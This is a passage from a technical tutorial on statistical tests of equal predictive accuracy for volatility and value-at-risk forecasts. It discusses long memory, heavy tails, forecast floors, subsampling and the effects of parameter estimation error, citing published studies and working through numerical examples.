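All these methods assume that the autocovariances of the differential have a finite sum. Volatility itself often seems to violate this assumption. In a series with long memory, the autocovariance at lag $j$ shrinks only in proportion to $j^{2\lambda-1}$, where the memory parameter $\lambda$ is between 0 and 0.5. The sum is infinite, and so is the long-run variance. The standard error of the mean shrinks in proportion to $T^{\lambda-1/2}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, quadrupling the data divides the standard error by only about 1.5 instead of 2.

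Long memory in volatility does not always reach the loss differential, because the parts common to both losses cancel. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, worked out when it does under squared error. A simple case shows why bias matters. If forecast 1 is always $c$ higher than forecast 2, and $e_t$ is the error of forecast 2, then

$$d_t = (e_t - c)^2 - e_t^2 = c^2 - 2c\,e_t$$

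Any long memory in the error passes into the loss differential. The effect is similar under QLIKE: if forecast 1 is always $k$ times forecast 2, the QLIKE differential is a constant plus $(1/k - 1)$ times the ratio of the proxy to forecast 2, so any long memory in that ratio also appears in the differential.

When both forecasts are unbiased, the loss differential has less long memory. If volatility and both forecasts have separate long-memory components with $\lambda = 0.4$, the differential has $\lambda = 0.3$. If all three components have $\lambda$ of 0.25 or less, the differential has no long memory. Good forecasts also follow the slow movements of volatility, which can remove more of the memory from their errors. These results assume normally distributed series, and Kruse and colleagues did not derive equivalent results for QLIKE.

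Under long memory, the probability that the usual test rejects a true null hypothesis approaches 1 as the test period grows. With only 50 observations and $\lambda = 0.4$, a nominal 5% test with a standard long-run variance estimate already rejected a true null about 65% of the time, and a fixed-smoothing version about 40%.

Kruse and colleagues then tested forecasts of the logarithm of S&P 500 realized variance over 3,883 days. They asked whether adding the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, improves HAR, and whether including price jumps separately improves it. The long-memory test in the table first estimates $\lambda$ and then uses the slower rate at which the standard error shrinks. Its ranges cover three bandwidths. All tests are one-sided, with a critical value of 1.645.

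| Change to HAR | Horizon | Mean squared error | Standard statistic | Long-memory statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the VIX | 22 days | 0.292 → 0.269 | 3.03 | 0.93 to 1.19 |
| Separate jumps | 1 day | 0.409 → 0.375 | 7.63 | 3.09 to 3.24 |
| Separate jumps | 5 days | 0.263 → 0.247 | 3.79 | 3.62 to 4.28 |
| Separate jumps | 22 days | 0.292 → 0.285 | 0.91 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Adding the VIX and separating jumps at a one-day horizon each reduced the squared error by about 8%, but only the gain from separating jumps stayed significant. The estimated memory of the loss differential was about 0.22 in the VIX comparison and about 0.1 in the jump comparison.

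The evidence against the VIX is weaker under QLIKE. Adding the VIX to plain HAR gave a significant gain in only one of seven long-memory tests, but adding it to the version with separate jumps did so in five of seven. The VIX may help even where the gain is not significant, since these tests have less power when the loss differential is persistent. Kruse and colleagues recommend reporting both the test in the table, which has more power, and a fixed-smoothing version, which controls size better.

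### Strong persistence in shorter samples

Estimating a memory parameter takes a lot of data. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, studied samples of 50 and 100 observations. Their loss differentials contain a component that fades more slowly as a parameter $\phi$ approaches 1. With 100 observations, a bandwidth of 4 and fixed-smoothing critical values, a nominal 5% test rejected as follows:

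| $\phi$ | Null hypothesis true | Null hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% |
| 0.85 | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 41.2% |

As persistence rises, the test first loses power and then begins to reject the null hypothesis whether or not it is true. By $\phi = 0.85$, a rejection is almost no evidence of a difference. Wider bandwidths reduce false rejections but do not restore power.

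Persistence in the loss differential can make a poor benchmark harder to beat than a good one. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model's forecasts of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over 44 quarters. Two quarters ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.35 and the constant's was 1.42. But the constant was wrong in the same direction for years, and the loss differential had a first autocorrelation of 0.83. With the variance estimated from the two slowest cycles, the test statistic was 1.91, below the critical value of 2.78. Using 12 cycles raised it to 3.67, enough to reject equal accuracy, but Coroneo and Iacone discard that result because using so many cycles makes false rejections likely. A constant-variance benchmark could cause the same problem in a volatility comparison, since it is too low throughout a long crisis and too high throughout a long calm.

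Like Diebold, they advise first examining the dependence of the differential, for example with a unit root test. If that test cannot reject a unit root, the differential may still be stationary, but it may be too persistent for the Diebold-Mariano test to be reliable in a sample of that length.

### When an average hides a change of winner

Even with a correct standard error, the test cannot detect advantages that cancel over the full period. Suppose 200 days of a 1,000-day test fall in a crisis. A neural network's QLIKE is 0.060 lower than GARCH's on those days and 0.015 higher on the other 800. The network's average advantage is $0.2 \times 0.060 - 0.8 \times 0.015 = 0$. The null hypothesis is therefore true, even though the network forecasts better during the crisis and GARCH forecasts better the rest of the time.

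When conditions change, the result depends on which dates the test covers. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, compared two GARCH models of IBM's daily variance, one with normal shocks and one with t-distributed shocks. Depending on when the test period began, the test significantly favoured the first model, significantly favoured the second, or found no significant difference. A researcher who tries several starting dates and reports only one can therefore obtain any of these results.

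Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommends measuring accuracy locally in such conditions instead of averaging over the whole period. She also warns against testing the models' parameters for breaks as a substitute, because breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. For example, a break might hurt both models equally and leave the difference in their accuracy unchanged.

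### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, proposed a test of whether two forecasts are equally good at every point in the test period. It computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window of $w$ days:

$$F_t = \frac{\bar d_t^{(w)}}{\sqrt{\hat V / w}}$$

Here $\bar d_t^{(w)}$ is the average differential in the window centred on day $t$, and $\hat V$ is usually estimated from the full test period. The researcher plots $F_t$ against time with one horizontal line above zero and one below, and rejects the null hypothesis if the path crosses either line.

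The lines must be further out than ±1.96 because the test uses many windows. If each window covers a tenth of the test period, ten of them fit without overlapping. Ten independent statistics would need lines at ±2.80 to keep the overall size at 5%, and the overlapping windows in between push the lines further out. The lines are closer to zero when the windows are longer.

In the crisis example, suppose the daily differentials have a standard deviation of 0.2 and no autocorrelation. With a 200-day window, the standard error of each local average is $0.2/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.014$. The path is near −1.1 in calm periods and rises to about 4.2 when the window covers the crisis, although the full-period statistic is close to zero.

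A short window gives noisy averages, while a long one can dilute the effect of a brief crisis. An R function by Krueger accepts windows from 10% to 90% of the test period, so the shortest window for a 1,000-day test period is 100 days, longer than many market crises. The function takes the two series of losses directly, so it works with QLIKE. But by default it includes no autocovariances in the variance estimate, so anyone using it for 22-day forecasts needs to set the number of lags.

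Several variants look for particular kinds of change. The 2010 version of Giacomini and Rossi's *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* adds a test for a one-time reversal in the forecasts' ranking. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, apply standard break tests to the mean of the differential. Crises also make the differentials more variable, which can distort the results of a test that assumes constant variance. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* addresses this by combining fixed-smoothing methods with a wild bootstrap, which simulates new series by multiplying each day's deviation by a random number, so the simulated series tend to be volatile on the same days as the original.

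Smetanina points out two limits of the fluctuation test. Each window uses only part of the data, which probably reduces the test's power. The test also shows which forecast was better at a given time in the past, but a forecaster can't tell from that which model to use next unless there was one clear and lasting reversal.

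## What happens when a few extreme days dominate the losses?

Even with the right correction for autocorrelation, the Diebold-Mariano test relies on a central limit theorem, which requires the loss differential to have a finite variance. Returns have such heavy tails that this condition can fail, especially under squared error. One or two crash days can then determine the sign of the average differential, and a longer test period does not make the p-value reliable.

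### The tail index

The tail index $\kappa$ measures how quickly large values become rare. For large $x$,

$$P(|d_t| > x) \approx C\,x^{-\kappa}$$

Doubling the threshold makes an exceedance eight times rarer when $\kappa = 3$, but only 2.8 times rarer when $\kappa = 1.5$. Moments of order above $\kappa$ are infinite, so the variance is infinite when $\kappa$ is below 2, and the mean does not exist when $\kappa$ is below 1.

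The normal limit needs a finite variance because, without one, a single day can outweigh all the others. The sum of $T$ independent differentials with finite variance typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is about 32 for 1,000 days. The largest single differential is of order $T^{1/\kappa}$. If $\kappa = 4$, that is of order 6 and hardly affects the sum. If $\kappa = 1.5$, the variance is infinite and the largest differential is of order 100.

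Squaring a variable halves its tail index. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) cites earlier estimates of about 3 for the tail index of stock returns. Realized variance is a sum of squared returns, so its index should be about 1.5. The squared error of a variance forecast may then have an index of 0.75, in which case its expected value would be infinite.

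### Which moments each loss needs

Under squared error, the loss differential between forecasts $h_1$ and $h_2$, with proxy $y$, is

$$d = (y-h_1)^2 - (y-h_2)^2 = (h_2 - h_1)(2y - h_1 - h_2)$$

and under QLIKE it is

$$d = \log\frac{h_1}{h_2} + y\left(\frac{1}{h_1} - \frac{1}{h_2}\right)$$

Multiplying the proxy and both forecasts by 100 multiplies the squared-error differential by 10,000 but leaves the QLIKE differential unchanged.

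The normal limit requires $E(d^2)$ to be finite. Under squared error, $d^2$ contains terms such as $h^4$ and $h^2y^2$, which have finite expected values if $E(h^4)$ and $E(y^4)$ are finite. With the squared return as the proxy, $y^4 = r^8$, so returns need a finite eighth moment. Under QLIKE, if neither forecast ever falls below some positive number $c$, the term in $y$ is at most $y/c$, and its square has a finite expected value if $E(y^2) = E(r^4)$ is finite. The logarithm adds almost nothing to this requirement.

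These results match the sufficient conditions in a 2006 draft by Patton. For squared error, he requires a finite fourth moment of the forecasts and a finite eighth moment of returns. For QLIKE, he requires finite moments of order slightly above 4 for returns and just above $2/e \approx 0.74$ for the forecasts. He recommends losses with $b \leq -2$, which include QLIKE, when it is doubtful that moments exist.

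If returns really have a tail index of 3, even their fourth moment is infinite, and Patton's condition fails for QLIKE too. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, because it ignores the tendency of forecasts to rise with volatility. Write the return as $\sigma z$, where $z$ is the day's shock, and let the two forecasts be $a_1\sigma^2$ and $a_2\sigma^2$. The QLIKE differential is then

$$d = \log\frac{a_1}{a_2} + z^2\left(\frac{1}{a_1} - \frac{1}{a_2}\right)$$

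Under QLIKE the variance cancels, so the normal limit depends only on the fourth moment of the shocks. If the shocks have a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, $z^2$ has a tail index of 3 and the limit holds. Under squared error, the same forecasts give a differential proportional to $\sigma^4$, which has a tail index of 0.75 if the heavy tails of returns come from $\sigma$.

QLIKE loses this advantage when one forecast does not rise with the variance. If one forecast is constant, the loss differential contains the proxy divided by that constant, so the tail index returns to 1.5. A neural network with an upper limit on its output can cause the same problem.

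### Evidence from variance forecasts

*Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails* (Yamashita, 2021), a presentation of joint work with Kim and Meddahi, estimated tail indices for the loss differentials in two published volatility comparisons, Hansen and Lunde (2005) and Bollerslev, Patton and Quaedvlieg (2016). The estimates were mostly below 2, so they don't support the usual assumption that the variance is finite. According to Frederiksen and colleagues, the working paper behind the presentation found indices below 1 for some realized-volatility forecasts under squared error.

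The thesis *Three Essays on Financial Risk Management and Fat Tails* (2020) also concludes that the variance of the loss differential is probably infinite, especially under squared error. It finds that replacing the normal critical values can change a test's result.

Such estimates are imprecise because they use only the largest observations. The commonly used Hill estimator divides each of the $k$ largest absolute differentials by the $(k+1)$th largest, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For independent data, its standard error is about $\kappa/\sqrt{k}$. An estimate of 1.5 from the 50 largest days therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.9, and clustering of extreme days makes the uncertainty larger.

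### How the test statistic behaves

Frederiksen and colleagues prove that when the tail index is between 1 and 2, the test statistic converges to a ratio of two dependent random variables with non-normal stable distributions. These distributions replace the normal as the limit for sums of terms with infinite variance. The distribution of the ratio depends on the tail index, how extreme days cluster, and whether those days mostly favour the same forecast.

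If one day dominates the losses, it enters both the average loss difference and its standard error, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic ends up near 1 or −1. Skewness can make the test misleading. Suppose forecast 1 is slightly better on most days but occasionally has a very large loss, and the two forecasts are equally good on average. Most test periods will contain fewer or smaller extreme losses than the long-run average implies. Forecast 1 then looks better than it is, and the standard error is too small because the missing losses would have increased it.

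Their formula gives the limit of the statistic a mean of about −0.6 when $\kappa = 1.5$ and about −4.7 when $\kappa = 1.1$, if the null hypothesis is true, the differentials are independent, and nine out of ten extreme values are on the same side. The standard normal distribution has a mean of 0.

Frederiksen and colleagues also simulated differentials in which half of each day's value carried over to the next. The table shows how often nominal 5% tests rejected a true null hypothesis. In the skewed columns, 90% of extreme shocks were positive.

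| Tail index | Diebold-Mariano, symmetric, 1,000 days | Diebold-Mariano, skewed, 1,000 days | Subsampling, skewed, 1,000 days | Subsampling, skewed, 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 50.4% | 31.2% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 15.3% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The paper's main rejection rate of 70% applies only to strongly skewed loss differentials with a tail index of 1.1, just above the value of 1 at which the mean stops being finite. At a tail index of 1.5, which is closer to what theory suggests for realized variance, the rate is 18%. Heavy tails do little harm if the differentials are symmetric. If they are skewed, more data does not fix the problem. With 100,000 days and a tail index of 1.5, the Diebold-Mariano test still rejected 16.3% of the time.

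### Subsampling

Subsampling takes the critical values from short stretches of the same data instead of from the normal distribution. Frederiksen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute $S = \sum d_t \big/ \sqrt{\sum d_t^2}$ over all $T$ days.
2. Choose a block length. Their rule is $1.5\sqrt{T}$, rounded down, which gives 47 for 1,000 days.
3. Compute the same statistic for every block of consecutive days: days 1 to 47, days 2 to 48, and so on. With 1,000 days there are 954 blocks.
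4. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block statistics.
5. Reject equal predictive ability at the 5% level if $S$ lies outside these percentiles.

The blocks have the same tails, skewness and short-run dependence as the full series, so the researcher does not need to estimate the tail index or the long-run variance. If one forecast is better, $S$ grows faster than the block statistics as the sample gets longer, so the test eventually detects the difference. In simulations with finite variance, the subsampling test had about as much power as the Diebold-Mariano test.

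The block-length rule is unsuitable for long forecast horizons. The statistic for a 47-day block cannot exceed $\sqrt{47} \approx 6.9$ in absolute value, however extreme the data. In the earlier example of overlapping 22-day forecasts, the long-run variance was 22 times the ordinary variance, so the correct critical value for $S$ is about $1.96\sqrt{22} \approx 9.2$. Subsampling with 47-day blocks would therefore reject a true null hypothesis at least 14% of the time. Forecasts at long horizons need longer blocks and a longer test period.

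When the tail index is below 1, the expected differential does not exist, and the procedure above has no power to detect this. Frederiksen and colleagues offer a modified version that multiplies $S$ by the average absolute differential, which makes the test tend to reject in large samples.

### A changed verdict on GARCH

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. They compared ten methods of forecasting 5% value at risk, the threshold that the daily return should fall below on only 5% of days. The test period covered 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. They scored the forecasts with the tick loss, which is standard for quantile forecasts, rather than QLIKE.

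A GARCH model estimated with a loss function designed for tail risk had the lowest average loss, and the Diebold-Mariano test found it significantly better than each of the other nine methods. With subsampling, its advantage over the three simplest methods, which use the returns of the last 125, 250 or 500 days, was no longer significant. Against the 500-day window, the Diebold-Mariano statistic was 3.76, above the critical value of 1.96. The subsampling statistic was 5.23, which is between its critical values of −2.09 and 6.29 and therefore not significant.

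The differential between those two forecasts had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and the rolling window had the larger loss in 86% of the most extreme values. Persistence may also have contributed to the wide critical values. A 500-day window adapts slowly, so it can do worse for months at a time, and the Diebold-Mariano test allowed for only 20 days of autocorrelation while the blocks covered 119. Even with 25 years of data, the evidence for GARCH was weaker than a statistic of 3.76 suggests, though this does not show that the rolling window is as good as GARCH.

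### Forecasts near zero

Under QLIKE, extreme losses can also come from forecasts close to zero. Once the effect of its starting value has faded, a GARCH(1,1) forecast never falls below $\omega/(1-\beta)$. With the parameters used earlier, that minimum is $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$, a fifth of the average variance. HAR and many neural networks have no such minimum, so researchers set a floor and raise any forecast below it to that value.

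The choice of floor can determine the test result. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 uncorrelated days, the Diebold-Mariano statistic was 2.37 in favour of the network. Suppose that on one of those days the network's output is negative, the realized variance is 1, and GARCH's loss is 0.3.

| Floor | Network's loss on that day | Average differential | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
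| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.014 | 2.12 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 0.009 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 94.4 | −0.079 | −0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 9,990 | −9.97 | −1.00 |

With a floor of 0.25, the network is significantly better. With a floor of 0.01, it has a much higher average loss than GARCH, but the difference is not significant. One bad day cannot push the statistic much beyond −1, because it inflates the standard error as much as the average. Four equally bad days, spaced far apart, would move the statistic to about −2, and GARCH would then be significantly better.

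A tiny floor such as 0.0001 prevents a division by zero, but it gives the day with the bad forecast the largest weight. A high floor replaces forecasts that may be correct in very calm markets. The smallest realized variance in the training data, which Christensen and colleagues used for HAR, is a reasonable floor because it does not depend on the test results. A network that forecasts the logarithm of the variance always gives a positive forecast after conversion, but that forecast can still be extremely close to zero.

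Papers should state the floor and how often it applied, and use the same rule for every model. *Information Flow and Market Risk* lists "numerical safeguards" among the conditions on which its conclusions depend.

### When the proxy is zero

When a day's squared return is zero, the normalised form of QLIKE, $x - \log x - 1$, contains the logarithm of zero. The loss differential is still well defined because $\log y$ cancels, leaving $d = \log(h_1/h_2)$.

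Software that calculates the two losses separately will subtract infinity from infinity and return a missing value. If the program then drops missing values, it removes days on which the lower forecast did better, which biases the comparison in favour of the higher one. Computing the differential directly from its formula, or using the shorter form of QLIKE, avoids this problem.

Replacing zeros with a tiny number such as $10^{-8}$ hardly affects the differential but changes the reported losses. With a forecast of 1, the normalised loss on such a day is 17.4. If 1% of days have a zero return, this adds about 0.17 to every model's average loss and makes percentage differences between models look smaller.

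### Tail-risk forecasts and scarce exceedances

A few days can also dominate when the variance is finite, if the informative days are rare. Comparisons of value-at-risk forecasts are the clearest case. Suppose that, at the 1% level, bank A forecasts a threshold of −2.0% and bank B the more conservative −2.3%. Under the tick loss, A's loss is 0.003 lower on each day the return stays above −2.0%. When the return falls below −2.3%, A's loss is 0.297 higher, which cancels the advantage from 99 of those ordinary days.

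An exceedance is a return below either threshold. If 250 days pass without one, A's loss is lower by the same amount every day. The estimated variance is then zero and the statistic is infinite, though the data contain almost no information about which forecast is better. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, concludes that the effective sample size is the number of exceedances, not the number of days. Accurate forecasts at the 2.5% level have about six exceedances a year.

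Coelho simulated pairs of interval forecasts with equal expected losses, so the Diebold-Mariano test should favour each one in 2.5% of samples. With 250 days of 99% intervals, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12.0% of samples with normal outcomes and 18.6% with heavier tails and changing volatility. It favoured the narrower interval in more than 5% of samples in every design where that interval was expected to miss fewer than 25 times.

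The test can also favour the worse forecasts. In simulations with changing volatility, *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) compared correct 1% value-at-risk forecasts with forecasts that wrongly assumed normal shocks and so understated the risk. With 251 days, the test significantly favoured the correct forecasts in 0.5% of samples and the wrong ones in 10.1%. It favoured the correct forecasts clearly more often only with 2,500 days, when the figures were 8.6% and 0.8%.

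The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction and Coroneo and Iacone's fixed-smoothing test changed the rates in Coelho's simulations by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both adjust for error in the variance estimate, but the problem here is skewness. A bootstrap-t test worked much better. It resamples the days, or blocks of days if they are dependent, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes critical values from the resulting distribution. Its rate in favour of the narrower interval was at most 3.6%, except in a case with only four expected misses, where it was 6.4%.

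Coelho then compared six models' forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall (the average return on days beyond the value-at-risk threshold) for seven stock indices. In 250-day windows at the 2.5% level, 73% of the significant Diebold-Mariano results favoured the less conservative model. Of these, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on all the other days, compared with 6.9% of the results that favoured the more conservative model.

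Variance forecasts scored with QLIKE are less vulnerable because every day provides some information, but using squared returns to measure variance still causes a mild form of the same bias. If the true variance is 1, forecasts of 0.80 and 1.27 have almost the same expected QLIKE. With normal returns, the lower forecast scores better on about 68% of days but loses by a larger margin on the rest. A standard approximation for skewed data suggests that, over 250 days, a nominal 5% test favours the lower forecast about 4% of the time and the higher one about 1%. Using five-minute realized variance instead nearly removes this difference because it is much less skewed.

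### What to report

The most informative figure is the share of the total differential from the ten days with the largest absolute differentials. In the example with a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.2, those ten days would contribute about 8% of the total on average if the differentials were normal, and rarely more than a third. A share of 80% would mean the result depends on a few events, in which case the paper should give their dates.

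A second useful figure is the largest squared differential as a share of the sum of all squared differentials. For 1,000 normally distributed observations, this share is about 1%. In the table of floors above, it is 50% with a floor of 0.10 and more than 99% with a floor of 0.01.

Researchers can also repeat the test without the ten days to see how much the result changes. This is only a sensitivity check, because crashes are often the days that matter most to a risk manager, and because two forecasts with equal expected losses over all days may have unequal expected losses once the worst days are removed.

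If either share is high, the paper should add a subsampling or bootstrap-t result and Hill estimates for several values of $k$. The bootstrap-t test suits loss differentials that are skewed but have finite variance, while subsampling also works when the variance is infinite. The results table should include each model's lowest forecast for QLIKE and the number of exceedances for tail-risk forecasts.

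## Does the test still hold when the forecasts come from fitted models?

A Diebold-Mariano test can correctly show that one set of forecasts is more accurate even when the model behind it is worse. Researchers estimate GARCH coefficients and network weights from limited data, and errors in these estimates make the forecasts less accurate. A good model with badly estimated parameters can therefore forecast less accurately than a cruder model with few parameters.

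Equal accuracy of the forecasts and equal accuracy of the models are different null hypotheses. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimated parameters of both models, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters, which the estimates would approach with unlimited data. The first hypothesis is $E[d_t(\hat\theta)] = 0$, and the second is $E[d_t(\theta^*)] = 0$.

Suppose adding ten variables to a linear regression would lower its squared error by 1% if we knew their coefficients. If the errors have constant variance, each coefficient estimated from $R$ days adds about $1/R$ of that variance to the expected squared error. With 1,000 days, estimating the ten coefficients adds about 1%, which cancels the gain from the extra variables. With 10,000 days, it adds only about 0.1%, so the larger model's forecasts would be about 0.9% better.

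The first hypothesis matters to a fund that must choose a forecast for tomorrow, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether volatility depends non-linearly on its past.

### Should out-of-sample tests compare models at all?

Diebold argues that the test suits only the first hypothesis. Comparing models on a test period discards information, because the earlier days don't enter the comparison directly. For nested models, the likelihood-ratio test uses all the data and has the highest power in large samples. For other models, he recommends criteria such as

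$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\log L, \qquad \text{SIC} = k\log N - 2\log L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of days and $L$ the maximised likelihood. The model with the lower value wins. An asymmetric GARCH model with one extra parameter must raise $\log L$ by more than 1 to win on AIC, and with 4,000 days by more than 4.1 to win on SIC. A test by Quang Vuong shows whether such a difference could be due to chance.

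Diebold also doubts that a separate test period protects against overfitting, since a researcher can try several split dates and report the one with the best result. He thinks out-of-sample comparisons are useful for showing when a model did well, for instance in recessions.

Hansen and Timmermann reply in *Comment* that a separate test period does make it harder to find a spurious winner. On average, fitting $k$ useless predictors lowers the sum of squared errors by $k$ times the error variance on the data used for fitting, and raises it by the same amount on new data of the same length. The penalty in AIC accounts for this total gap of $2k$.

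They simulated a search through regressions with four useless predictors each. On the data used for fitting, a single regression beats the true model by a "significant" margin 5% of the time. To have the same chance on new data, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20. They concede that searching over the dates that split the fitting data from the new data can raise a 5% rejection rate above 20%, and they recommend reporting results on both.

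In *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, Clark and McCracken (2010) think the best argument for out-of-sample tests is that they can detect changes in predictive ability that full-sample tests miss. Out-of-sample tests are also more practical for neural networks than AIC and SIC, which need a maximised likelihood and a meaningful parameter count. A network whose training stops early has neither. One also cannot compare the likelihood of a GARCH model for returns with that of a HAR model for realized variance, because the models describe different data.

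### When estimation error matters

Kenneth West worked out in 1996 how to test the second hypothesis with estimated parameters. With $T$ test days,

$$\sqrt{T}\,\bar d(\hat\theta) \approx \sqrt{T}\,\bar d(\theta^*) + F\,\sqrt{T}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$$

The ordinary test is based on the first term on the right. The second term comes from estimation error, and $F$ is the slope of the expected loss differential with respect to the parameters, at their best values. Estimation errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, so the second term's typical size is proportional to $F\sqrt{T/R}$.

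Clark and McCracken list three cases in which the ordinary standard error is still correct:

- The test period is very short compared with the estimation period, so $T/R$ is close to zero.
- The slope $F$ is zero, which usually happens when the researcher fits and tests the models with the same loss.
- With an expanding window, the extra variance and the covariance between the two terms happen to cancel.

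Otherwise West's formula adds the missing variance, in an amount that depends on the estimation window. If $T = R$, the variance of the parameter estimates gets a weight of 1 when the researcher estimates them once, 0.67 with a rolling window and 0.61 with an expanding one. If $T$ is a quarter of $R$, all three weights are between 0.21 and 0.25. For rolling and expanding windows, the formula also includes the covariance.

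GARCH models often meet the second condition under QLIKE, because maximum likelihood with normal returns minimises the same loss. Since QLIKE is proxy-robust, the parameters that minimise its expected value with squared returns also minimise it with any other unbiased proxy, even if the GARCH equation is wrong. The GARCH part of $F$ is then zero, but the other model's part may not be.

### Nested models

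West's theory requires the loss differential to vary at the best parameters. Nested models can violate this. Take a network that uses the GARCH forecast $h_{1,t}$ as an input and multiplies it by a correction:

$$h_{2,t} = h_{1,t}\,\exp[\,g(x_{t-1})\,]$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ contains other information from the day before, and setting the output weights to zero makes $g = 0$. If $x_{t-1}$ has no predictive value beyond GARCH, then $g = 0$ is the best choice. The two forecasts are then identical at the best parameters, so $d_t = 0$ every day. Its variance is therefore zero, which violates Diebold's assumption that the variance is positive.

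In practice the fitted weights are not exactly zero, so the program still returns a statistic. But the loss differential then comes only from estimation error, which makes the network slightly worse than GARCH. This disadvantage and the standard error shrink together as the sample grows, so their ratio, the test statistic, is not centered on zero even in large samples.

For a regression with $k$ useless extra coefficients, estimated once on $R$ days and tested on $T$ days, the statistic is centred near $-\tfrac12\sqrt{kT/R}$. With ten extra coefficients, 3,000 estimation days and 1,000 test days, the centre is about −0.9, and a one-sided 5% test in favour of the larger model would reject less than 1% of the time. The test is therefore biased against the larger model and can easily miss a real but modest gain.

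With rolling or expanding windows the distribution is not normal either, because each test day later becomes estimation data. Clark and McCracken derived the limiting distributions for linear regressions under squared error, and published critical values for simple cases. For other linear cases they use a bootstrap. For one-day forecasts it works as follows:

1. Fit the smaller model and keep its fitted values.
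2. Fit the larger model and keep its residuals.
3. Multiply each residual by a random standard normal number and add it to the smaller model's fitted value. The artificial data then satisfy the null hypothesis.
4. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on the artificial data and record the test statistic.
5. Do this many times, and reject at the 5% level if the real statistic exceeds 95% of the artificial ones.

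*Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* partly supports Diebold. It shows that a test of this kind with an expanding window is asymptotically equivalent to one based on simple Wald statistics, which researchers normally use to test coefficients directly.

### The Clark-West adjustment

Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simpler solution, which removes the penalty for estimation error from the larger model's loss. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the smaller and larger models. The adjusted differential is

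$$e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (h_1 - h_2)^2\right] = 2e_1(e_1 - e_2)$$

If the smaller model is correct, $e_1$ is unpredictable. Using $h_2$ instead of $h_1$ as the forecast then raises the expected squared error by exactly $(h_1-h_2)^2$, so subtracting this amount makes the expected differential zero. The test uses the mean of the adjusted differential and standard normal critical values, which are approximately correct.

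Suppose GARCH has an average squared error of 2.00 and the network 2.01, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.05. The adjusted differential is $2.00 - (2.01 - 0.05) = 0.04$ in favour of the network. If this is significant, the network's extra inputs contain useful information. But the network's forecasts were still slightly worse, so a risk manager would have no reason to switch to it. Hansen and Timmermann add that adjusting the comparison in favour of large models in this way weakens the protection against data mining that a separate test period offers.

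The adjustment depends on the algebra of squared error. A researcher who subtracts $(h_1-h_2)^2$ from a QLIKE loss gets a meaningless number. The corresponding expression for QLIKE is

$$(y - h_1)\left(\frac{1}{h_1} - \frac{1}{h_2}\right)$$

where $y$ is the proxy. It has mean zero if GARCH gives the true variance and the proxy is unbiased. Clark and West's results do not cover it, so anyone who used it would first have to check its size by simulation. Their results also do not cover neural networks, where many different hidden weights give the same forecast once the output weights are zero.

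### Testing the whole forecasting method

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the first hypothesis. They compare forecasting methods, each of which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the length of the estimation window. In their theory, the window stays at a fixed length while the test period grows, so estimation error never vanishes and even nested models produce different forecasts. The test can use the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic with normal critical values. Their framework also allows Bayesian and non-parametric methods, and data whose distribution changes over time.

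The result applies only to the window used. A network that beats GARCH when both use the last 1,000 days might lose when both use 250. An expanding window does not fit the theory, because its estimation error vanishes as the window grows. Clark and McCracken note that the approximation relies on a window that is small compared with the test period, so 3,000 days of estimation and 500 of testing would fit it poorly.

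The conditional version has a stronger null hypothesis:

$$E[d_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = 0$$

Under this hypothesis, nothing known the evening before helps predict which forecast will do better. To test it, the researcher chooses some variables known at that time, multiplies each by $d_t$, and tests whether all the products have mean zero.

In the earlier crisis example, the network's QLIKE was 0.060 lower on 200 days and 0.015 higher on the other 800, so the average differential was zero. Suppose a rule fixed in advance identifies each of those 200 days the evening before, and the daily differential has a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The t-statistics for the two groups are 4.2 and −2.1. Their squares add up to 22.5, above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two restrictions. The conditional test therefore rejects equal predictive ability, and the manager can use the rule to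 switch between the forecasts.

### A statistic that diverges

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, challenges the claims of Giacomini and White and of Diebold that the statistic is asymptotically normal. He gives a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true and the statistic diverges with probability 1.

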